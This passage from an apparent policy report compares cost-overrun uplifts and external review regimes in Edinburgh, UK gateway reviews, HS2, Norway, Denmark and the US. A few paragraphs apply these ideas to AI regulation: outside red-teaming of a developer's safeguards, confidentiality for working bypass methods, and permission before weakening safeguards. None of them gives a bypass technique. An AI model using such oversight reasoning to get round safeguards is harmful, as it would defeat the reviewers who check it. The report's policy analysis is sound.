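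The Edinburgh Tram Inquiry identified the terms of the main construction contract as the primary cause of the extra cost. The contract price was £238.6 million, but the contractors eventually received £427.2 million for a shorter line. The £189 million increase was about two-thirds of the overrun. The price depended on a list of assumptions, including that the design would not change significantly and that the pipes and cables would be out of the way. Both sides knew when they signed that some were false. Each false assumption entitled the contractors to more money and time, and they usually could not start the affected work until both sides had agreed on its cost. In 2009 work on Princes Street, the city's main shopping street, stalled after a dispute over a bus lane in which the two sides were less than £1,500 apart. The contractors breached the contract by refusing to start, but still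 won better payment terms.

Moving the pipes and cables cost about £50 million more than planned. The company had cut the risk allowance for this work from £11.5 million to £8.5 million. On one 700-metre stretch, workers found 302 pipes and cables still in the way after the first contractor had supposedly finished. These obstructions also delayed the main contractors and added to their claims, so the overrun can't be divided neatly between the two contracts.

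Better governance might have caught the problems before anyone signed the contract. The council carried the whole risk of an overrun, but its senior officials did not commission detailed outside reviews of the project or the contract, even though their own staff had recommended both. Scottish ministers made things worse in 2007 when they withdrew the national transport agency, Transport Scotland, from close oversight and removed the points at which it could have held the project back, while still paying a £500 million grant. The Scottish Government has stressed that nine of the Inquiry's ten headline causes of failure concern the council and its company. That count is fair, but the tenth cause, the withdrawal of Transport Scotland, removed a check on both of them.

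The councillors who made the decisions also had false information. In May 2008 a report to them wrongly stated that 95% of the combined construction and vehicle costs were fixed and that the work on pipes and cables was on time and within budget. In June 2007 Audit Scotland, the public spending watchdog, had written that the project's management arrangements "appear sound", though it warned that the project might miss its cost and time targets. Its review was short, and a manager at the company had withheld two slides that showed the design running late. When council staff wanted the consultancy Turner & Townsend to examine the risks in detail that autumn, the company objected and persuaded the council's directors to rely on a much shallower gateway review.

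### Letting a project argue its factor down

The company reduced the uplift by claiming credit for a finished design and cleared streets before it had either, and it kept the reductions when its plans failed. In *The Inquiry Report*, Hardie recommends that a future light rail project with such work unfinished should either wait until it is done or write a new business case based on the true assumptions. He also recommends that outside consultants review the risk assessment at every stage and report to both the project's owner and the company managing it.

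A rule could also tie the reduction to something a project team can't dispute. The 2004 guidance suggested lowering the uplift in proportion to the share of the budget already spent, so a 57% uplift would fall to 40% once the team had spent 30% of the money. This is crude, and it weakens the incentive to prepare well because a team gets no credit for work done before construction starts. Flyvbjerg told the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry that he would make an exception for a team with a documented record of beating the average, but had never come across a case where the exception proved justified.

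The Edinburgh case doesn't show how strict such a rule should be. The project got a public inquiry because it went badly wrong, whereas a team that gets its uplift reduced and then finishes within budget is unlikely to get one. We therefore can't tell from this case how many reductions are justified, or how many good projects a stricter rule would block.

The Edinburgh tram project shows what a regulator should ask for before granting a reduction. An AI developer might seek a lower factor on its risk estimate because it plans to monitor how people use a model and block dangerous requests. Under a rule like Edinburgh's, a convincing description of the plan could be enough to get the reduction. A safer rule would grant it only after outsiders had tried and failed to get past the working safeguards, and would restore the full factor as soon as somebody succeeded.

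## The UK's gateway reviews of major projects

The shallow review that Edinburgh's council settled for in 2007 followed a procedure the government had launched six years earlier. In HM Treasury's *New Government procurement technique will save millions for front line services* (2001), ministers promised that major civil projects would pass through each of five gates only "when given a green light to do so". Peter Gershon, head of the Office of Government Commerce (OGC), which was in charge of the reviews, added that projects that did not meet its criteria would not proceed. By March 2009 the OGC had carried out 1,228 reviews of high-risk projects. The National Audit Office's *Assurance for high risk projects* (2010) found no example of a project that had stopped because of a red rating in a gateway review.

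### The gates

The Treasury announced gates 1 to 5 in 2001. By 2003 the OGC was also running Gate 0, for programmes whose purpose was still open to question.

| Gate | Current name | Main question for the reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Strategic assessment | Does the programme fit the government's wider aims, and is it achievable? |
| 1 | Business justification | Is there a sound case for the project? |
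| 2 | Delivery strategy | Is this the right way to buy and deliver it? |
| 3 | Investment decision | Should the government award the contract? |
| 4 | Readiness for service | Is the project ready to go live? |
| 5 | Operations review and benefits realisation | Has it delivered what the business case promised? |

Two of the gates can be repeated. The Infrastructure and Projects Authority's *Gate 0 Review* places the first strategic assessment before any public commitment and repeats it when the programme's aims change, a new person takes charge, or its sponsors become concerned. NISTA's *Gate Review 5* schedules the first benefits review around the handover to the people who will run the service, another 6 to 12 months later, and the last shortly before the service contract ends. Gate 5 reviewers also check whether the figures in the business case were right and pass them on for use as benchmarks,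 which are the kind of record that percentage uplifts depend on.

### How a review works

NISTA now runs the procedure, which begins with the project team filling in a form to score the risk of its own project. The score generally determines whether NISTA or the department runs the review. In 2010, project owners told the National Audit Office that teams could manipulate the form to change how much scrutiny they got.

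NISTA then needs at least 12 weeks to assemble a team. Most reviewers are accredited civil servants from outside the project. If nobody suitable is free, NISTA can hire contractors, and the project pays for them. The review itself traditionally takes four or five days.

In its briefing note *Undertaking Project and Programme Assurance Reviews* (2026), NISTA tells reviewers to present a draft report on the last day to the senior responsible owner, the official accountable for the project's success, and to deliver the final version within five working days. The report usually makes six to eight recommendations. The owner can correct factual errors but can't negotiate the rating.

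The report goes to the owner and NISTA, and later to the next review team. NISTA may also pass it to the Treasury. The companion note for project teams calls the owner the "primary client", although the reviewers formally work on behalf of the department's accounting officer, the senior official who answers for its spending. NISTA says the reviewers are there to help the project succeed. They must dispose of the project's documents within five working days of delivering the final report, which makes it harder to check later how they reached their rating.

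A gateway review lasts five days, which is short for a project worth billions. The National Audit Office found in 2010 that the reviews tended to rely on opinion, with too little measurement of cost and progress, and that they left long gaps between gates. It recommended placing permanent reviewers alongside the riskiest projects, as the oil company Shell did. Shell's reviewers reported directly to the board and could order a further review immediately.

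### What a red rating obliges anyone to do

A green rating means the project is ready for the next stage. An amber rating means it can go ahead on conditions, and the team must report to NISTA and the Treasury as it meets each one. A red rating means success "appears to be unachievable" and the project should not proceed until the team has dealt with the major problems and somebody has confirmed that it is still viable.

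Gateway reviewers can recommend stopping a project but, according to NISTA's briefing note, have no authority to stop it. If they give a red rating, NISTA must tell the accounting officer, the Treasury and the Cabinet Office. A red rating also normally leads to a second review, 8 to 10 weeks later, of the team's plan for fixing the problems. UK government guidance on ratings describes this second review as automatic, but NISTA's briefing note asks reviewers to discuss with the project's owner whether it is needed.

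Ministers, the department and the Treasury hold the power to stop a project. Since 2011 the Treasury has required a review before it approves each of the three business cases, so a red rating can lead it to refuse the money. This gives the reviewers influence if they report before the approval. Once the government has signed the contracts, stopping the project costs much more and a red rating is easier to ignore.

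The colours have also changed meaning. The High Court's *Office of Government Commerce v Information Commissioner* (2008) explains that the ratings of 2003 and 2004 showed only how soon a team should act on the recommendations, not the health of the project. By 2012 officials were rating their confidence that a project would succeed, on a five-step scale that added amber-green and amber-red to the three main colours. The scale now has three steps again, but a red from 2026 does not mean the same thing as a red from 2004.

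### Four bodies, and not much more power

Gateway reviews were mandatory under the OGC, but in practice departments could choose how closely to follow the rules, and some projects skipped gates. In 2011 Prime Minister David Cameron gave the new Major Projects Authority a formal mandate. Every major project needed a plan that tied its reviews to the Treasury's approvals. Project owners had to carry out the reviewers' recommendations or formally declare why they had not.

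The National Audit Office's *Assurance for major projects* (2012) judged the new reviews more exacting, but found that the authority still could not stop a project or withdraw its funding. The authority was also understaffed. It had 28 staff, compared with 45 in the unit it replaced, but reported on 205 projects instead of 40. Departments supplied too few reviewers, partly because reviewing did little for a civil servant's career. In 2011, three team leaders each led seven reviews, although the authority expected most leaders to do about two.

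The Infrastructure and Projects Authority took over the reviews in 2016. On 1 April 2025 the government merged it with the National Infrastructure Commission, which advised on long-term needs, to form the National Infrastructure and Service Transformation Authority (NISTA). The reviewers' role is still advisory.

### The portfolio at 31 March 2026

NISTA's annual report covers the Government Major Projects Portfolio, a list of central government's largest and riskiest projects. According to NISTA (2026), the portfolio contained 189 projects with a combined whole-life cost of £924 billion.

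| Rating | Projects | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 29 | 15% |
| Amber | 109 | 58% |
| Red | 34 | 18% |
| Exempt | 17 | 9% |

The 17 exempt projects have no published rating, because the government can withhold information on grounds such as national security.

These figures mix NISTA's ratings with project owners' ratings of their own work. The published rating is NISTA's if it supported or reviewed the project in the previous six months, and the owner's otherwise. NISTA has also built an AI tool to flag projects likely to turn red, mainly to help with those it isn't watching closely. But the tool relies on data from departments, so it may miss problems that a project team hasn't noticed or reported.

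There were three more red projects than the year before. NISTA attributes the higher percentage of red projects mostly to changes in the portfolio, since 38 of the 42 projects that left were green or amber. Those departures can explain why the percentage rose, but not why there were more red projects. Three red projects left and one improved to green, so at least about seven others must have turned red or joined the portfolio as red.

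The government also plays down what red means. The foreword to the annual report says a red rating "does not mean failure", and NISTA adds that ambitious projects are often red early on, while their scope and cost are unsettled. That is reasonable, but it fits poorly with the definition of red, which is that success appears unachievable.

On 1 April 2026 the government cut the portfolio to about 80 projects. The UK government's *Government refocuses major projects to boost delivery of national priorities* says that the number of large projects had grown, and that a shorter list would let NISTA put its experts where they add most and make departments clearly responsible for the rest. According to Infrastructure Intelligence's *Government's Major Projects Portfolio cut by more than half*, departments now manage the reviews of projects off the list, although the Treasury still scrutinises the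 spending of those that need its approval.

The shortage of reviewers in 2012 makes the first reason believable, because a few thorough reviews are probably worth more than many thin ones. The second is more doubtful, because departments gain both responsibility for over a hundred projects and control over who examines them. A department that wants its project to go ahead is in much the same position as Edinburgh's tram company.

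### High Speed 2

High Speed 2 (HS2) was planned as a fast railway from London to Birmingham, with branches on to Manchester and Leeds. It is now one of three "mega projects", a category the government created in 2025 for its largest programmes. Reviewers from the Major Projects Authority reported on it in November 2011, and ministers approved the plan two months later. The authority first published its ratings in 2013, and HS2's was amber-red, the second-worst of the five levels.

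A more specific warning came in December 2016, when an adviser wrote in a confidential report for the Infrastructure and Projects Authority that HS2 was highly likely to go over budget, perhaps by as much as 60%. The report was still secret when Parliament passed the act authorising the first phase in February 2017. Newspapers obtained it in 2018.

By 2019 costs had risen so far that the government ordered a special review, led by Douglas Oakervee, a former chairman of the company building the line. He recommended continuing, with reservations. Boris Johnson's government agreed in February 2020 and let main construction begin that April. In July 2023 the Infrastructure and Projects Authority published red ratings for the London to Birmingham line and its extension to Crewe. That October Rishi Sunak, by then prime minister, cancelled everything north of Birmingham. The remaining line was still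 red in the ratings published in 2025.

Sunak might well have ordered the cancellation without the red rating, because HS2's soaring cost was public knowledge by then. The earlier ratings are easier to interpret. HS2 spent years at amber-red while Parliament authorised it and ministers committed the money, so the reviewers' doubts were evidently not enough to hold it back.

In June 2025 James Stewart, a former head of the government's infrastructure unit, published a review of how the Department for Transport had governed HS2. He concluded that political pressure to keep the project moving had caused construction to start before the design was mature. He also criticised the original ambition for an exceptionally fast railway, contracts that left most of the cost risk with the taxpayer, and the department's weak oversight. Ministers accepted all of his recommendations.

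Reviewers should find an immature design at Gate 3, just before the government commits to construction. Edinburgh's tram company also signed its main contract with the design unfinished. In both cases people inside the project knew that the design was incomplete, so another warning would have added little. A rule against signing until an outsider had confirmed that the design was ready might have delayed both projects but saved a good deal of money.

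### Did the reviews change outcomes?

The bodies that ran the reviews have claimed large benefits. In 2001 the Treasury expected savings of £500 million a year, based on pilots that had identified potential savings of up to £150 million. The OGC later credited the reviews with over £700 million of savings. The Major Projects Authority's *MPA Annual Report 2013* (2013) claimed that over two-thirds of projects would deliver on time and on budget, "more than double the historic success rate". Those projects had not yet finished, so the claim compares a forecast, which is prone to optimism bias, with a record of actual results.

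In 2010 the National Audit Office, an independent auditor, found strong evidence that gateway reviews had helped individual projects. Of the people it surveyed, 96% thought the reviews added something to departments' own checks, but 68% felt they had not picked up problems in time. In a sample of projects, the auditors also found cases where reviewers had missed well-known causes of failure.

They also argued that gateway reviews would pay for themselves even if they rarely worked. A review cost about £40,000, and all the central checks on high-risk projects cost £8.3 million a year. Cutting the projected overrun on large defence projects by a tenth would save about £500 million. This is a good reason to try reviews, but it doesn't show that they work.

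Reviews seem to have mattered in a few cases. The Major Projects Authority examined the NHS's National Programme for IT, a troubled attempt to computerise patient records. Its findings, along with work by the auditors and a parliamentary committee, were a key factor in the decision to dismantle the programme. Doubts raised by reviewers and others also informed the government's withdrawal from its first competition to build a carbon capture plant.

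In 2010 the National Audit Office asked the government for a way to measure what reviews achieved. Two years later the government still didn't have one, and the National Audit Office concluded that the Major Projects Authority did not know what effect it was having on projects.

Comparing reviewed projects with unreviewed ones wouldn't establish whether reviews help, because the riskiest projects get the most reviews. Suppose, using invented numbers, that risky projects normally overrun by 60% and ordinary ones by 20%, and that a review cuts any overrun by 10 percentage points. If only the risky projects are reviewed, they will overrun by 50% and the others by 20%, so reviews will look harmful even though they helped every project that had one.

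Following the same projects over time has a different flaw. Projects tend to get a red rating when they are going unusually badly, and some would have recovered anyway. NISTA reports that 18 projects moved from amber to green in the latest year, but nobody can tell from that figure how many needed a reviewer to improve.

The April 2026 cut to the portfolio offers a better test of what central reviews achieve, because the projects that narrowly stayed in should be fairly similar to those that narrowly dropped out. If the government tracked both groups to completion, the difference in their overruns would give a rough estimate of the reviews' effect. The comparison would be imperfect because NISTA keeps projects partly based on where it expects to help most. It would also need records of final cost and delay for projects that have left the portfolio, and in 2012 the portfolio data did not record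 outcomes even for projects still in it.

### Confidentiality and publication

Officials have defended the secrecy of gateway review reports since the early years of the reviews. In 2004 a minister told the House of Lords that the report belonged to the project owner and that confidentiality promoted "an open and honest exchange", according to Hansard.

The argument over publishing gateway reviews reached the courts with the costly and controversial identity card scheme, which had Gate 0 reviews in 2003 and 2004. In January 2005 a member of the public asked for both reviews, and an MP, Mark Oaten, asked for the ratings. The OGC refused both requests. According to the High Court, the OGC argued that publication would deter owners from asking for reviews and make interviewees and reviewers less candid. The Information Commissioner, who enforces freedom of information law, ordered disclosure,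 and a tribunal agreed after finding the OGC's evidence on confidentiality unconvincing. The High Court set aside the tribunal's decision in 2008 because the tribunal had relied improperly on the views of a parliamentary committee. A second tribunal also ordered disclosure, and the government released the reviews in 2009.

The OGC's first argument holds only if reviews are voluntary, because an owner who has to have a review can't be deterred from asking for one. The worry about interviewees is more serious, but reviewers already keep interviewees' comments anonymous, and NISTA removes reviewers' names from any report it releases. Anonymity protects people less well on a small team, where colleagues can guess who said what.

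Publication could make reviewers more or less blunt. Some would soften a verdict that might embarrass a minister, while others would be more careful to report a serious problem if the public could later see that they had missed it. Most reviewers are civil servants judging other civil servants' projects, so they already have a reason to be gentle when reviews are private.

Keeping reviews secret also has drawbacks. In 2013 the Information Commissioner ordered the release of the November 2011 review of HS2, but the transport secretary vetoed the order in January 2014. When MPs first voted on the bill to build the line three months later, they had the review's amber-red rating but not the reviewers' full reasons for it.

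As a compromise, the government has published most projects' ratings every year since 2013, but not the reports behind them. The Cabinet Office has defended withholding the reports by saying that reviewers need a "safe space" in which they don't expect imminent publication. Collins claims in *Maude gives up on plan to publish regular reports on major projects*, a post on a campaigning blog, that the minister responsible wanted to publish the reports but feared losing the support of senior civil servants. The National Audit Office has pressed for more openness, arguing that it makes departments more accountable and encourages them to cooperate. Some departments told it that publishing milestones would create useful pressure, while others feared less frank discussions and damage to commercial negotiations.

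There is little hard evidence on whether publishing ratings makes them more lenient. In early 2012, before the government published any ratings, 39 of 205 projects (19%) were rated red or amber-red. In 2026, 18% were rated red. The comparison is weak because the projects and the rating scale have both changed, but it gives no sign that officials began hiding bad news once the ratings were public.

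The case for secrecy is stronger for what people say in interviews than for the verdict. A regulator that required reviews of AI safety cases could keep the interview notes confidential and publish the rating, the main reasons for it and the developer's response. It would have to withhold some technical details, such as working methods of bypassing a model's safeguards. It should publish only ratings given by the reviewers, so that nobody mistakes a developer's opinion of its own system for an independent one.

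## Norway, Denmark and the United States: checks and margins required before funding

In Britain, uplifts and gateway reviews developed as separate procedures under different officials. Norway and Denmark combined them. Before parliament approves the money, an outsider checks the cost estimate and a rule determines the margin added to it. The United States has a similar arrangement for cities seeking federal public transport grants. The three schemes differ in how they set the margin and who holds it once the project is under way.

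### Norway's two reviews

Norway has required outside reviews of its largest state projects since 2000, after a series of big overruns in the 1980s and 1990s. According to SKUP's *Kvalitetssikret etter alle statens regler*, an account by investigative journalists, only a minority of the working group behind the scheme, from the Ministry of Finance, wanted every project to have both a P50 and a P85 budget. The minority's proposal was eventually adopted.

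The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's current rule, *The State project model* (2025), took effect on 21 November 2025. It covers projects likely to cost more than 1 billion kroner, or 300 million for digital projects. The ministry that wants the project must first compare doing nothing with at least two different kinds of solution. Outside reviewers check that comparison (QA1, for quality assurance) before the government chooses an option. After more detailed planning, reviewers check the management plan and cost estimate (QA2), and only then can the government ask parliament for the money.

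A project with no real alternatives can get an exemption from QA1, but not from QA2. The state companies that build Norway's railways and many of its main roads are not covered by the QA2 rule and arrange their own checks.

The reviewers are private consultants. According to the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), seven consortia have held a framework agreement with the Ministry of Finance since September 2023. The Ministry of Finance commissions each review jointly with the ministry responsible for the project, so one of the reviewers' two clients probably wants the project to go ahead.

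A Norwegian QA2 review takes two to five months, according to NTNU's *The quality assurance scheme*, compared with about a week for a British gateway review. If the documents are inadequate, the QA2 reviewers stop until they get better ones. They must also recommend budget figures, whereas a British gateway team gives the project a colour rating.

### A target for the agency and a limit from parliament

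Every Norwegian project gets two budgets. The agency in charge must aim for a target, normally P50. Parliament approves a higher limit, normally P85 minus the value of the "reduction list", a ranked list of cuts the project could make if costs rise.

Suppose a new prison has a P50 of 2 billion kroner and a P85 of 2.3 billion, and its planners have listed possible cuts worth 100 million. The agency's target is the P50, 2 billion, and parliament's limit is the P85 minus the possible cuts, 2.2 billion. For a project with its own allocation, like this one, the government's proposal must specify who can release the 200 million between the target and the limit. For roads, railways and defence, the Norwegian Ministry of Finance requires any use of the margin to come out of money already allocated, so a road that draws on its margin may leave less money for other roads.

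The limit is tighter than "P85" suggests, because the prison has an 85% chance of staying within 2.2 billion only if its managers make the cuts when costs rise. They can cut a wing only before it is built.

### How 111 Norwegian projects turned out

NTNU's Concept research programme has followed the scheme since 2002, with funding from the Ministry of Finance. It has compared 111 finished projects with their budgets. According to Volden (2025), in *Nytt fra Concept-programmet*, the projects cost on average 5% less than parliament's limit, but 27% exceeded that limit and 58% exceeded the agency's target.

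The 5% figure overstates the scheme's success because the limit includes the margin. Klakegg (2025) reports in *State of Norwegian Projects* that 94 projects had an average overrun of 4.4% against the P50 target, and that 41% of them finished below it. In *Cost and schedule performance in large government projects*, Welde and Engebø (2024) consider the Norwegian record better than most in the international literature.

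The results also show whether a P85 budget holds 85% of the time, which British reviewers wanted to check for their own uplifts. If the limits had been at P85, about 17 of the 111 projects would have exceeded them. About 30 did, which is too many to be due to chance. The reduction lists explain some of the difference, since the limit starts below P85 and some projects may not have made their cuts. Planners may also underestimate how bad outcomes can get, even after months of outside review. Their estimates were better in the middle of the range, where about 64 projects exceeded a target that about 56 should have exceeded.

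Norway controls delays less well than costs. About half of the projects finished late. The average delay was ten months, but the median was two, because some defence projects took far longer than planned. About a third of the projects met their targets for both time and cost.

Performance seems to be getting worse. NTNU's *Norwegian QA scheme* (2016) reported that 80% of projects were within budget, compared with 73% of the 111 projects. Volden also describes a negative trend, and Welde and Engebø warn that some large projects under construction are having trouble with costs and schedules.

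More recently, government building projects have mostly stayed within their cost limits. Statsbygg, the state's builder, completed 15 of 16 projects at or below parliament's limit in 2025 (Statsbygg 2026). The first stage of Oslo's new government quarter cost over 2 billion kroner less than its limit. But politicians had decided in 2022 to move parts of it to later stages, so some of the apparent saving may be work that the state still has to pay for.

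Welde and Klakegg (2022), in *Avoiding Cost Overrun Through Stochastic Cost Estimation and External Quality Assurance*, studied 96 projects and credited the good results to better estimating methods combined with outside review. It is hard to tell how much each contributed. Norway's road agency began using probability-based estimates in the mid-1990s, several years before the reviews started, so costs might have improved without the reviews.

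*Kostnadskontroll i prosjekters tidligfase* (Welde, Aass and Haaskjold, 2025) describes a study of Sweden's national transport plans, which follow a different planning process. The study found that costs rose by only 1% on average after formal approval, but had already risen by 69% before it. A country's budgets can therefore be accurate at approval because most of the cost increases have already happened.

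### The growth that happens earlier

Norway had the same problem. One study of road projects found that costs rose by 1% from the approved target, 38% from when the project entered the national transport plan, and 53% from its first mention in parliament. These figures cover different numbers of roads (31, 21 and 15), so they aren't strictly comparable, but the differences are large. Measuring only from the approved target misses the earlier increases.

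The government added QA1 in 2006 partly to control this early growth, but it didn't work well at first. In 27 projects that went through both reviews, estimates rose by 43% on average between QA1 and QA2, after inflation. From the first idea to QA2, they rose by about 200%. If both averages describe the same projects, a typical one that started at 1 billion kroner reached about 2.1 billion by the first review and 3 billion by the second. More than half of the increase came before any outside reviewer saw the project.

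People become attached to a project before anyone has a realistic estimate of its cost. By the time the real cost is known, ministers may have promised a road and dropped the alternatives. A later review can then produce an accurate budget for a project the government should not have chosen.

The finance ministry tightened the rules in 2017, and planners now have to work towards a cost target, set at P50 after the government has chosen a concept, and log every change that affects the cost. Welde and colleagues examined 20 projects and found that estimates at the end of planning averaged 3% above the target. Another study, of 12 projects, found that estimates had fallen by 3% between QA1 and QA2. But some of those projects had also shrunk, so the public may have got less for its money.

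Welde and colleagues conclude that the new rules work largely as intended, and most of their interviewees agreed. But their 3% figure excludes any growth between the choice of concept and the later setting of the target, a gap they recommend studying. They also found that the change logs often omitted who had made a decision or what it cost, details an outside reviewer would need.

Norway's experience supports Feakins and colleagues' objection to AI safety cases written at the end of development. A late reviewer could still estimate the risk well, but by then the developer would have spent the money and perhaps announced the product.

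### Denmark's fixed percentages

Danish planners used to set the allowance for each project individually. In 2006 Denmark replaced this with fixed uplifts for state roads and railways, under a scheme called Ny Anlægsbudgettering (New Construction Budgeting). At first every project got an uplift of 50% on the early study and 30% on the detailed plan that parliament uses to decide whether to build. Since 2019, roads on land have had smaller ones:

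| Project type | Early study | Decision to build | Held by the project | Held centrally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railways, and roads over or under salt water | 50% | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| Roads on land | 40% | 15% | 10% | 5% |

A railway with a base estimate of 1 billion Danish kroner therefore appears in the early study at 1.5 billion. If the base estimate is unchanged at the decision to build, the total falls to 1.3 billion. The agency building the railway gets 1.1 billion, and the remaining 200 million goes into a reserve that the transport ministry holds for all its projects. To draw on the reserve, the agency must be able to document what has changed since parliament's decision and how much the change costs, according to Transportministeriet's *Hovednotatet for Ny Anlægsbudgettering* (2024), the ministry's main guidance.

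A shared reserve can cover needs that separate reserves with the same total could not. Suppose ten such railways each contribute 200 million to the central reserve, and three of them later need 500 million each. The reserve holds 2 billion, which is enough for all three. If each project had kept its own 200 million, those three would each have been 300 million short, while the other seven would have had 1.4 billion between them that they didn't need.

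Politicians sometimes approve a project on the early study alone. The uplift then stays at 50%, with 30% going to the agency and 20% to the central reserve. Requiring a bigger margin makes sense when less planning has been done. The drawback is that the agency's own reserve is three times as large as it would have been after proper preparation.

Projects expected to cost more than 350 million Danish kroner also need an external check at both stages. In an answer to parliament, Denmark's transport ministry says an impartial third party checks the documentation for the quantities and unit prices. This review is narrower than Norway's, but it covers the base estimate, which a fixed uplift does not check.

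### Why Denmark cut the uplift for roads

In September 2019 the transport minister told parliament's finance committee that road projects had repeatedly spent less than their budgets. Transport- og Boligministeriet's *Justering af korrektionstillæg på vejprojekter* (2019) therefore halved the final uplift for roads on land, from 30% to 15%. The ministry left the percentages for railways unchanged because few railways had been finished under the scheme, and several unfinished ones had needed money from the central reserve.

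Denmark took almost 13 years to collect enough results to correct the figure for roads, and it still couldn't correct the one for railways. Correcting a factor on the risk of an AI catastrophe this way would take far longer.

The minister's reasoning wasn't conclusive, because road projects could also have underspent if construction had been unusually cheap in those years. Cutting only the central share offers some protection, since each project keeps its 10% for ordinary surprises.

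The Danish parliament's auditors warned that the model should not encourage systematic over-budgeting, as Rigsrevisionen's *Beretning om budgetteringen af Vejdirektoratets vejprojekter* records. Norway's P85 limit, by contrast, is supposed to leave most projects with money to spare. The Danish model aimed to come as close as possible to the actual cost, according to Rigsrevisionen's *Brug af ny anlægsbudgettering i projektet Den nye bane København-Ringsted*, an audit note on a new railway. By that standard, consistent underspending is a mistake, and it ties up money that could have built other roads. Whoever sets a margin therefore has to decide first whether the adjusted figure is meant to be close to the actual cost or unlikely to be exceeded.

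A later, broader audit, Rigsrevisionen's *Time consumption and finances in state construction and infrastructure projects* (March 2025), covered 120 projects due for completion between 2018 and 2022. About 60% were late, by two and a half years on average. Of the 101 that had finished, for which costs were available, about 20% went over budget and 40% came in under. The overruns totalled 4.8 billion Danish kroner, more than three-quarters of it on one university building in Copenhagen. The savings totalled about 8 billion.

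The audit doesn't isolate the effect of the uplifts, because it also covered prisons, barracks and universities under five other ministries. It does show that protecting the budget does little to keep projects on schedule. As in Norway, projects kept to their budgets better than to their deadlines.

### The American factors

The Federal Transit Administration (FTA) gives grants to cities and transit agencies, known as sponsors, for new railways and other public transport. Its contractors review the sponsor's estimate and, according to FTA's *OP40 Risk Contingency Review* (2022), confirm that the sponsor has an appropriate budget, schedule and plan for dealing with risks. They first assess how far the project has progressed, which FTA's *Oversight Procedure 40 Risk and Contingency Review* (2024) describes as necessary before the detailed work on risk.

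The contractors then remove every allowance for risk from the sponsor's estimate. FTA (2011) told them to take out hidden contingency as well as the openly labelled kind. After that, they apply a factor, called beta, to what remains. OConnor (2011), a senior risk manager in the programme, explains that earlier reviews had run simulations using the sponsors' contingency levels. Removing the allowances first makes the result depend much less on the sponsor's view of its risks.

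Beta indicates how wide the range of possible costs is, and it falls as the project gets past each type of risk. Slides on lessons from the 2007 financial year, by FTA (2014), give a standard set of values. For one category of work, such as stations, with a stripped estimate of $100 million, they work out like this:

| Risks dealt with so far | Beta | Top of the range |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 2.50 | $250m |
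| Design | 2.00 | $200m |
| Bidding | 1.75 | $175m |
| Early construction | 1.35 | $135m |
| Middle of construction | 1.20 | $120m |
| Late construction, about 90% complete | 1.05 | $105m |

The factor would reach 1.00 only if no risk remained. Under this scale, a sponsor can't claim credit for an unfinished design the way Edinburgh's tram company did.

A single scale doesn't suit every category. Garay (2011) suggested a factor that starts and ends lower for vehicles, starts higher for land, and falls quickly for design work. This is sensible because a city buying standard trams knows their price much better than it knows what a reluctant landowner will accept. But more categories mean more judgements for a sponsor to dispute.

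Garay also found that people misread the results. Some didn't know whether an estimate within the range was good enough, or whether the sponsor needed enough money to reach the top. The Norwegian rule settles this question by assigning P50 to the agency and P85 to parliament.

Nobody seems to have counted how often the final costs of American projects fell within the predicted range, as was done for 111 projects in Norway, so the factors may be too high or too low. O'Connor believed that credible baselines had helped officials win support for their recommendations on two large railway projects, but that shows only that people trusted the figures. In 2019 GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised FTA's guidance on cost estimates. The guidance was spread across 14 documents, 11 of them written for FTA's contractors, and did not discuss how to test which assumptions affected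 the cost most.

The stripping step would be useful for AI because a risk estimate can contain hidden caution, much as a budget can contain hidden contingency. One developer might assume that every attacker is an expert, while another assumes that most are amateurs. If a regulator multiplied both estimates by ten, it would count the first developer's caution twice, and the second developer's estimate would still be too low. Reviewers would have to adjust both estimates to the same assumptions before applying the factor.

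### Do projects spend the margin because it is there?

A common objection to margins is that people spend whatever money they have. *Room to Manoeuvre* (Torp, Jordanger and colleagues, 2019) traces this objection to the writer C. Northcote Parkinson and notes that critics raised it against Norway's scheme in 2000. Flyvbjerg has also argued that a project is very likely to spend its contingency.

The Norwegian results contradict the strong version of this claim, that projects always spend their margins. In Klakegg's sample, 41% of projects finished below the agency's target, so they used none of the margin between the target and parliament's limit. On average, final costs were 4.4% above the target and 4.8% below the limit, which means projects used roughly half of the margin.

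Slightly more than half of the projects exceeded their P50 targets, so some agencies may still have relaxed because they knew more money was available. The targets may equally have been a little optimistic, and the averages don't show which explanation is right.

The owner of Norway's new National Museum in Oslo held a reserve equal to 15% of the project's budget. In 2016 the expected cost rose almost to the owner's limit, and the P85 forecast, the cost that the project had an 85% chance of staying within, exceeded it. The owner reorganised the project and pushed the managers to cut risks and find savings. By March 2018 the forecast was about 400 million kroner below the limit. Torp and colleagues credit the regular updating of forecasts, which let the owner see the problem while there was still time to act. Their account is not independent, since one of them worked on the project and others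 had helped with its cost analysis, and the museum was unfinished when they wrote.

Danish road projects left so much of their reserves unspent that the ministry cut the reserve percentage. Holding part of the reserve centrally may have helped limit spending, because an agency had to justify any request for more money. But the evidence doesn't prove this, since the projects might have left just as much unspent if their own budgets had included the whole margin.

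Researchers could use the 2019 change to test whether projects spend money because they have it. The change halved the final uplift for road budgets but not for railway budgets. If projects do spend what they have, road costs should have fallen relative to their base estimates after the change, compared with railway costs. If spending depends on the problems a project meets, the smaller reserve should have made little difference. Researchers would need to wait until enough new roads are finished, and check that planners hadn't raised their base estimates to make up for the smaller uplift.

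In the United States, the sponsor has to provide the contingency in its own budget, and FTA's contractors check whether it is enough. The sponsor has a reason to protect this money, because it has to find more if the contingency runs out. But it is also the party most tempted to spend spare contingency on extra features. The Norwegian and Danish arrangements guard against that better, provided the ministry can refuse a request, which may be difficult if its reputation depends on the railway.

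A regulator could divide a risk limit for AI in the same way. It could hold the developer to a stricter limit than the one at which it would block the system, and require the developer to get permission before using the margin between the two, for instance by weakening a safeguard or giving the model new tools. Use of the margin would be harder to notice than in construction, where invoices show that a builder has gone over the target. An AI developer may not find out that its safeguards have become less effective until somebody gets past them.

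## Multipliers on estimated risk in banking and spaceflight

A bank learns at the end of each trading day whether it lost more than it had predicted. Since the 1990s, regulators have multiplied each bank's own estimate of its risk by a factor, which they raise when this record shows that the estimate was too low. Researchers funded by NASA later proposed a factor for the estimated chance of losing a spacecraft. Both factors adjust an estimate of risk, so they are closer to what an AI regulator would need than an uplift on estimates of a railway's cost.

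### Value at risk and the factor of three

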